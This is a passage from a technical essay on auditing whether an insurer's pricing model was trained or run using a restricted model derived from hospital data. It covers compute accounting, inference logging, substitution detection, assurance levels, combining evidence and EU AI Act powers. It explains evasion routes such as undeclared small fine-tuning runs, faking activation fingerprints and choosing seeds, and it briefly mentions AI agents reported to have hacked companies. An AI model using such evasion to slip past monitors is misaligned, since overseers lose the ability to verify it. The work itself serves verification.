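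Another experiment used a skill the student didn't have, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student learned part of the skill from unrelated text, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. When it trained on the text alone, it did no better than always guessing the average.

Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that such transfer matters in commercial training. Nobody has yet shown a medical skill passing through rewritten insurance claims. Still, the experiments strengthen the case for treating every teacher model as an ancestor of the models trained on its outputs.

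Clause 2 of the hospital's rule defines any model trained on data from D as a descendant of H. A narrower rule could apply only if H made a difference. Because D is B trained on H, the auditor would have B do the same task as D and compare their outputs. If they matched, the insurer could keep P. This would be fairer to an insurer that used D only to correct spelling, but each dispute would need a new experiment and an agreed limit on how different the outputs may be. The test could also miss small differences that carry a trait. The broad definition is easier to enforce because proof that the insurer used D is enough. It places little burden on an honest insurer, since many other models can correct spelling.

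### Accounting for all computing power

An audit of P cannot show that the insurer trained nothing else. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes the same point about disclosed training transcripts, which don't prove that a company has no undisclosed models. Shavit's solution is for an auditor to know about every chip and be able to explain what each one was doing, so that no chip time is left for an undeclared run.

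In Shavit's system, governments track specialised AI chips from the factory so that each has a known owner. Software built into each chip saves a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run and must produce the one that explains any hash an inspector finds. Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips, and they also look for signs of tampering.

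*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar method that relies on a registry. A data centre lists all its work, an auditor checks the list by repeating some of the jobs, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues add that power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place, for comparison with the declared total. They also point out that the auditor must rule out hidden data centres as well as account for the known ones.

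This works well for large models. Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100 chips and the forbidden part of a run takes as much computation as training GPT-3, which would take one chip 3,640 days at full speed. To finish within 30 days, the company has to use at least 121 chips. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, so 95% of those chips will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has about an 11.5% chance of revealing the run, and inspecting 20 chips gives a 91% chance of detecting the run.

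P is far smaller. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so if B has seven billion weights, P's whole run took at most

```
6 × 7,000,000,000 × 327,680,000 = 1.4 × 10^19 operations
```

GPT-3 took about 23,000 times as many. A single H100 can do 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day at full speed. At the more realistic speed of 5,000 tokens a second, P's run takes about 18 hours on one chip. Here is how that compares with the company's 1,000 chips over a month:

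```
Total capacity       1,000 chips × 30 days     30,000    chip-days
One run like P's     1 chip × 18 hours              0.76 chip-days  (0.0025%)
1% error in the accounts                          300    chip-days  (almost 400 such runs)
```

Even if an inspector could account for 99% of the computing time, the remaining 1% would be enough to produce almost 400 secret versions of P. The saved hashes wouldn't help much either. If each chip saves one hash every ten days, there is a 93% chance that the chip used for a secret run saved none during it, so even an inspector who examined all 1,000 chips would probably find nothing.

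The researchers who propose these systems accept this limit. Shavit says his system does not apply to small-scale training, and he acknowledges that fine-tuned models can also cause serious harm. Baker and colleagues deal only with work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. In an example very close to the hospital's problem, they say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data but not necessarily one about 100% of it, because a small amount of computing could break the second rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tamper-resistant chips. Developers would have to compromise many of them to evade rules on building advanced models, but only "a few" to evade rules on fine-tuning.

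Accounting for computing power could still support an audit of B if B's developer is under suspicion. P is easier to audit, because a secret model on a rented machine breaks the hospital's rule only if it helps set prices or train a model that sets them. The auditor can therefore watch the pricing service instead of every computer the insurer might use. This would expose a secret model that sets prices directly, but not one that only labelled P's training data.

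### Hospital records supplied at the moment of use

The insurer can break clause 4, which forbids using H as input, by adding a hospital record to P's input when it prices a policy. All five of its claims about P would still be true, since the files match, the training was clean, and P answers customers. Baker and colleagues also count users' prompts to a model among the data that rules may cover.

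The auditor needs a log of the complete input behind every price, including any documents the software looked up automatically. They can then repeat a random sample of past decisions by giving the audited copy of P the logged input, using the same settings, and comparing the result with the price the customer was charged. A mismatch means the log is incomplete, a different model ran, or an employee changed the price by hand. If 2% of prices depended on something missing from the log, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

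The test would miss a hospital record that didn't change the price, although the insurer would have gained nothing from it. If a hospital document appears in the log, the customer may have supplied it, which the rule allows, so the auditor would have to ask how the insurer obtained it. Records of the hospital's invented patients help answer that question, because no customer could have submitted them.

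### A different model after the audit

Repeating past decisions also reveals that the insurer has switched models, provided the new model prices some of the sampled policies differently. A sample from the whole year covers the months between audits, while a visit to the data centre shows only what the insurer runs that day. Scher and Thiergart suggest a stronger check for AI models in general, which is to confirm inside a secure enclave that the weights and code in use are the ones evaluators tested.

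Many model changes will be innocent. For example, an insurer may retrain its pricing model every few months as new claims come in, and each new version has its own lineage. The insurer should give the auditor a manifest for each version before using it, and the log should record which version set each price. The auditor can then distinguish a declared update from an undisclosed switch.

### Lost records and hidden records

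Honest companies also lose files when an engineer leaves, a disk fails, or somebody deletes old checkpoints to save space. To an outsider, this can look just like concealment.

The seriousness of a missing record depends partly on what it could have hidden. If the insurer has lost checkpoints 37 to 41 but used repeatable settings, the auditor can repeat the training from B and compare the final hash with P's, so the loss hides nothing. Losing the original claims export is more serious because nobody can recreate it, and it might have contained D's scores. A deletion that follows a schedule written a year earlier is less suspicious than one made the week after the auditor announced a visit. The auditor can also look for copies in backups and ask staff separately what happened.

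Even a suspicious gap is weak evidence of a violation. If violations are rare and accidental losses are not, most insurers with a missing export will be honest. The same problem arises with false alarms from ancestry tests.

Verification proposals handle this by making the gap a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural breach, even if no one proves a more serious one. Shavit proposes that inspectors investigate whenever an owner reports many chips lost or destroyed. Clause 5 of the hospital's rule works similarly, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether somebody lied. An honest insurer can protect itself by storing a sealed copy of the export with a third party before training begins.

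## Carrying out the audit and reaching a verdict

The auditor must collect several kinds of evidence about P, in an order that gives neither the insurer nor the hospital a chance to cheat.

### The order of the work

1. The hospital, the insurer and the auditor agree on the rule's six clauses, who has to prove what, and a list of restricted models. The list names D and every other model that the software firm trained on H. They also agree on the tests, the limits for passing them and who settles disputes.
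2. Each party publishes its commitments before anyone hands over a file. The insurer commits to B, C, P, the code, the checkpoints and its pricing log. The hospital commits to H and its marker phrases, and the firm commits to the order in which D trained on H.
3. The auditor checks the hashes, signatures, dates and token counts, then looks for models missing from the record. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to get a complete inventory of the models a company built or changed during the period and compare it with the logs of training jobs. A job that matches no listed model needs an explanation.
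4. The auditor uses a public random number to choose which segments to re-run. For P, they can repeat all 100.
5. The auditor tests P for descent from each restricted model.
6. The auditor confirms that P is the model answering customers.
7. The auditor reads the full inputs behind a sample of prices, checks who had access to H and D, and interviews the engineers.
8. The auditor sends the insurer a draft report so that it can correct factual errors, then issues the final version.
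9. When the insurer updates P, the auditor repeats the work from step 2.

The auditor runs the cheapest checks first. If P's hash doesn't match the manifest and the insurer can't explain why, the auditor doesn't need to rent a machine yet.

### Checking which model sets the prices

If the insurer runs P in a secure enclave, the auditor can compare the model's hash in each session's signed report with the hash of the audited copy. Without an enclave, the auditor can recompute a sample of past answers.

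An auditor who simply compared old and new answers would wrongly accuse honest insurers, because rounding differences can change a model's output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model was given the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the token it scored highest.

Karvonen and colleagues designed a comparison that tolerates small differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software commonly adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the random seed can recreate the same random numbers:

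```
Next token    P's score    Random number    Total
low              2.0            0.1          2.1
medium           1.5            0.9          2.4   (highest)
high             0.5            0.3          0.8
```

If the insurer's log contains "medium" at this point, the gap is zero. If it contains "low", the gap is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. Rounding might reverse the order of two totals that are almost equal, but it is unlikely to do so here. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. They can run each logged answer through P in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it again.

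Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The number of tokens needed to detect a change depended on how large the change was:

| Change to the running model | Output tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | About 300 |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens kept in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |

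At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection score for 4-bit weights was above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The test was weaker when the two sides used different hardware. In that case, for the largest model, it couldn't reliably detect a small change in how much randomness the software added. The auditor should therefore use the same type of chip and the same software as the insurer. If the insurer runs Q, the compressed copy of P, the auditor also has to recompute the answers with Q, or the compression will look like a violation.

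These experiments changed how a model ran but left its training the same. A secret model that started from D would probably differ from P by more than rounding in the weights, but the auditor should confirm this by building a few such models and running the test on them.

The auditor needs fewer answers when each one is longer. If P writes 200-token assessments, two are enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but if it returns only a five-token price, the auditor needs 60. Averaging over many answers could hide the fact that an insurer sends one application in 50 to another model, so the auditor should look at the largest gaps as well as the average.

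The insurer mustn't choose the seeds, because it could try thousands until P gave the price that D recommended. The contract could require the insurer to derive each seed from a hash of the application, or to run P without randomness.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which revealed 4-bit weights after only two tokens. These fingerprints show that a model processed a text, not that it wrote it. A company trying to save money would gain nothing by faking them, because it would have to run the correct model anyway. But an insurer trying to hide D might accept the expense of running both models. It could have D write the assessment, then run the text through P to produce genuine fingerprints.

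*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check that needs no weights, seeds or token probabilities. The auditor asks the service everyday questions, using at most a few hundred output tokens, and compares the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. The method is meant to catch providers that quietly substitute a cheaper model. It would work on a chatbot but not on a pricing service that accepts only application forms.

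### Three levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of safety and security at leading AI companies. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the two highest.

Auditing one small model against one rule should cost much less. The costs below assume that an auditor charges $2,000 a day and a rented GPU costs $3 an hour:

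| | Signed records only | Records, re-runs and ancestry tests | Attested training and site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's time | 5 days | 30 days | 100 days a year |
| Cost | $10,000 | $63,000 | $200,000 a year, plus the cloud company's fees |
| What the insurer discloses | Hashes, settings, signed statements | Also weights, code, claims and sampled prices, in a sealed room | Also its premises, access logs and staff |
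| What the auditor can confirm | The file is the one the insurer declared | Also that P came from B and C, and that P set the sampled prices | Also that P set every attested price, with better evidence on who labelled C |

**Signed records.** P's manifest passes the auditor's checks, but it could have passed even if P had started from D. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that auditors at the lowest level they define take a company's statements largely at face value and can't detect intentional concealment. Relying on signed records is reasonable when a violation would do little harm or the developer has little to gain from one. For example, they would probably be enough if the insurer used P only to sort incoming mail.

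**Re-runs and ancestry tests.** The auditor repeats P's training from B on C in a sealed room and gets the same final hash, which makes most comparisons of weights unnecessary. The re-run can't show who labelled the claims, so the auditor still tests whether P shares D's characteristic mistakes. These tests require training 19 control models and 40 models with deliberate violations. With the re-run, that makes 60 runs of 18 hours each, or about $3,240 of computing. Nearly all the cost of the audit is the auditor's time. This level of scrutiny is justified for a model that prices insurance for thousands of people. For a base model, the auditor could re-run only a sample of training segments, so the conclusion would be weaker.

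**Attested training and inspections.** The insurer trains P in an enclave at a cloud company the hospital has approved, and attaches enclave reports to its pricing sessions. Inspectors visit without notice, test whether the pricing team's computers can reach D, and question staff. The enclave hashes the data without revealing it, so the auditor may see fewer insurance claims than at the middle level, but the auditor sees much more of the company. This level makes sense if a violation would affect a whole country's patient records, or if the restricted data is military.

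Brundage and colleagues use similar methods at their two highest levels, which they considered infeasible for leading AI companies in January 2026. Parts of this level are already practical for P because one machine is enough to train P. Even at this level, the insurer could run D on a rented computer that inspectors don't know about.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether D labelled the claims in C. A test changes the odds of a violation only if violators and honest insurers fail it at different rates:

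```
odds after failing = odds before × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate
```

If 4% of insurers use a restricted model to label claims, then before the test the odds that an insurer is in violation are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. Test 1 looks for D's characteristic mistakes. If it detects 60% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of honest insurers, a flag multiplies the odds by 60 ÷ 5 = 12. The odds are then 1 to 2, a 33% chance of a violation.

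Test 2 compares P's answers with D's and has the same assumed rates. If the tests were independent, failing both would raise the chance to 86%. But both tests use the same control models. If those controls came from a region with different illnesses, an honest P could look suspicious on both tests. Assume that, among insurers that fail test 1, 90% of violators and 80% of honest insurers also fail test 2. Here are the results for 10,000 insurers:

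| Evidence | Violators | Honest insurers | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 9,600 | 4% |
| Fails test 1 | 240 | 480 | 33% |
| Fails both, if the tests are independent | 144 | 24 | 86% |
| Fails both, if the tests are related | 216 | 384 | 36% |
| Fails test 1, and an employee reports D's use | 72 | 5 | 94% |

The second test adds almost nothing when the tests are related. An auditor who multiplied the two results as if they were independent would calculate an 86% chance when the correct figure is 36%. The last row assumes that employees would report 30% of violators and falsely accuse 1% of honest insurers. An employee's report adds much more than the second test because it comes from a different source, provided that the employee didn't already know about the failed test.

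A pass calls for the same caution, because an insurer that passes test 1 still has a 1.7% chance of being a violator. Passing several related tests would lower this chance only slightly.

Baker and colleagues combine six sources of evidence on large AI projects: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call these sources largely independent, though some can fail for the same reason. For example, if one loyal engineer working alone labelled the claims, the auditor would probably learn nothing from either a whistleblower programme or interviews.

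The starting figure of 4% is also a guess. Failing test 1 would imply an 11% chance of a violation if the starting figure were 1%, and a 75% chance if it were 20%. The auditor should report the result for several starting figures and keep a separate calculation for each way of breaking the rule. The contract could, for example, require further investigation if the chance of a violation is above 25%, and a finding of violation only if it is above 95%. Before reaching that finding, the auditor would look for direct evidence, such as the software firm's logs of requests to D.

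### When records are missing

Missing records make P fail under clause 5, but the report should still distinguish "records missing" from "violation found". Either finding requires the insurer to withdraw P, but only the second is an accusation that the insurer used hospital data.

Suppose the insurer has lost the original claims export. The auditor could allow 30 days to search backups. During that time, the insurer would price policies with the last model version that passed. If nobody finds a copy, the insurer would make a new export while the auditor watches, leave out any field whose origin nobody can explain, and train a replacement model on it. Training takes about 18 hours, so an honest insurer can recover fairly quickly.

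An insurer might also have the records and refuse to show them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as they can under financial auditing standards, with arbitration if the parties disagree. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, if a state refuses, inspectors may presume it has broken the underlying rule. The hospital's contract doesn't need to go that far, because clause 5 already makes P fail. If a refusal counted as proof that the insurer had used H, an insurer with a genuine privacy objection could face damages for something it hadn't done.

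### Who may audit

The auditor should have no financial interest in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that payment not depend on the result, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Other fields often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence.

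They also warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. Letting the hospital choose wouldn't be neutral either. The contract could require both parties to pay a fixed fee in advance and let an arbitrator pick the auditor from an agreed list.

Trade secrets are a reasonable concern, but other industries have ways to protect them. Companies considering a merger often use "clean teams", people who can see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An auditor who has read the insurer's pricing code could similarly agree not to work for a competitor for two years. Software can also limit what each side sees. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested mutually protected evaluations in secure enclaves, though only on small systems that weren't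 in commercial use.

### What the European Commission can demand

The hospital must rely on its contract for access, but the European Commission has legal powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, as published online by the Commission, it can require a provider to hand over documentation and other information. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider, including for misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

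*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's rules for inspecting a model. The Commission can request the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model, and its access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. It can make the provider switch off logs that would record what its inspectors do, so the provider can't learn which tests they chose. When it appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep business secrets confidential.

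These powers wouldn't let the Commission enforce the hospital's contract. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model only to check compliance with the Act when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It could question B's developer about its duties under the Act, but national authorities would normally oversee P because it is a specialised pricing model.

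*Article 74*, in the European Commission's online text, normally makes the country's financial supervisor the authority for an insurer's high-risk AI system. The supervisor gets full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this. It can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found other checks insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights. The duties that such an audit would check won't apply to P until December 2027, and they don't include the hospital's rule. The hospital should therefore write its own access rights into the contract, and the Commission's list of weights, code and hosting systems is a good template.

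Regulators also have limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. Gao (2026), in a Chinese article for the news site Yicai, reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement. The Commission has opened channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers at AI providers. These channels could produce evidence that no test on a model would find.

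The Commission's first major investigations may not concern lineage. On 6 December 2026 it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could open that month.

### The verdict on P

Suppose the insurer passes an audit at the middle level. The auditor's report could include this summary:

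```
Model          P, hash 7c1e
Prices         150 sampled, 1 June to 30 November 2026
Assurance      records, full re-run, ancestry tests
Confirmed      B, C and the declared code produce P exactly
               P gave the 150 sampled prices
Not found      hospital records in C or in the sampled inputs
               signs that D labelled the claims
Not excluded   D labelled claims before the export
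               (our test detects an estimated 60% of such cases)
Result         pass
Valid until    P or its settings change, or 30 November 2027
```

The hospital can use the "not excluded" entry to see what risk remains and decide whether to pay for inspections. P still passes because the insurer produced the records that clause 5 requires and the auditor found no violation.

The expiry date matters because a report on one version of P is not evidence about the next. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse or go under review after a material change. The pricing service could compare P's hash with the one on the certificate every day and alert the auditor if they differ. If the insurer retrains P every three months, repeating each run takes a total of 72 hours of machine time a year. The auditor can reuse the checks on B, but has to trace each new batch of claims because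 D could have labelled those too.
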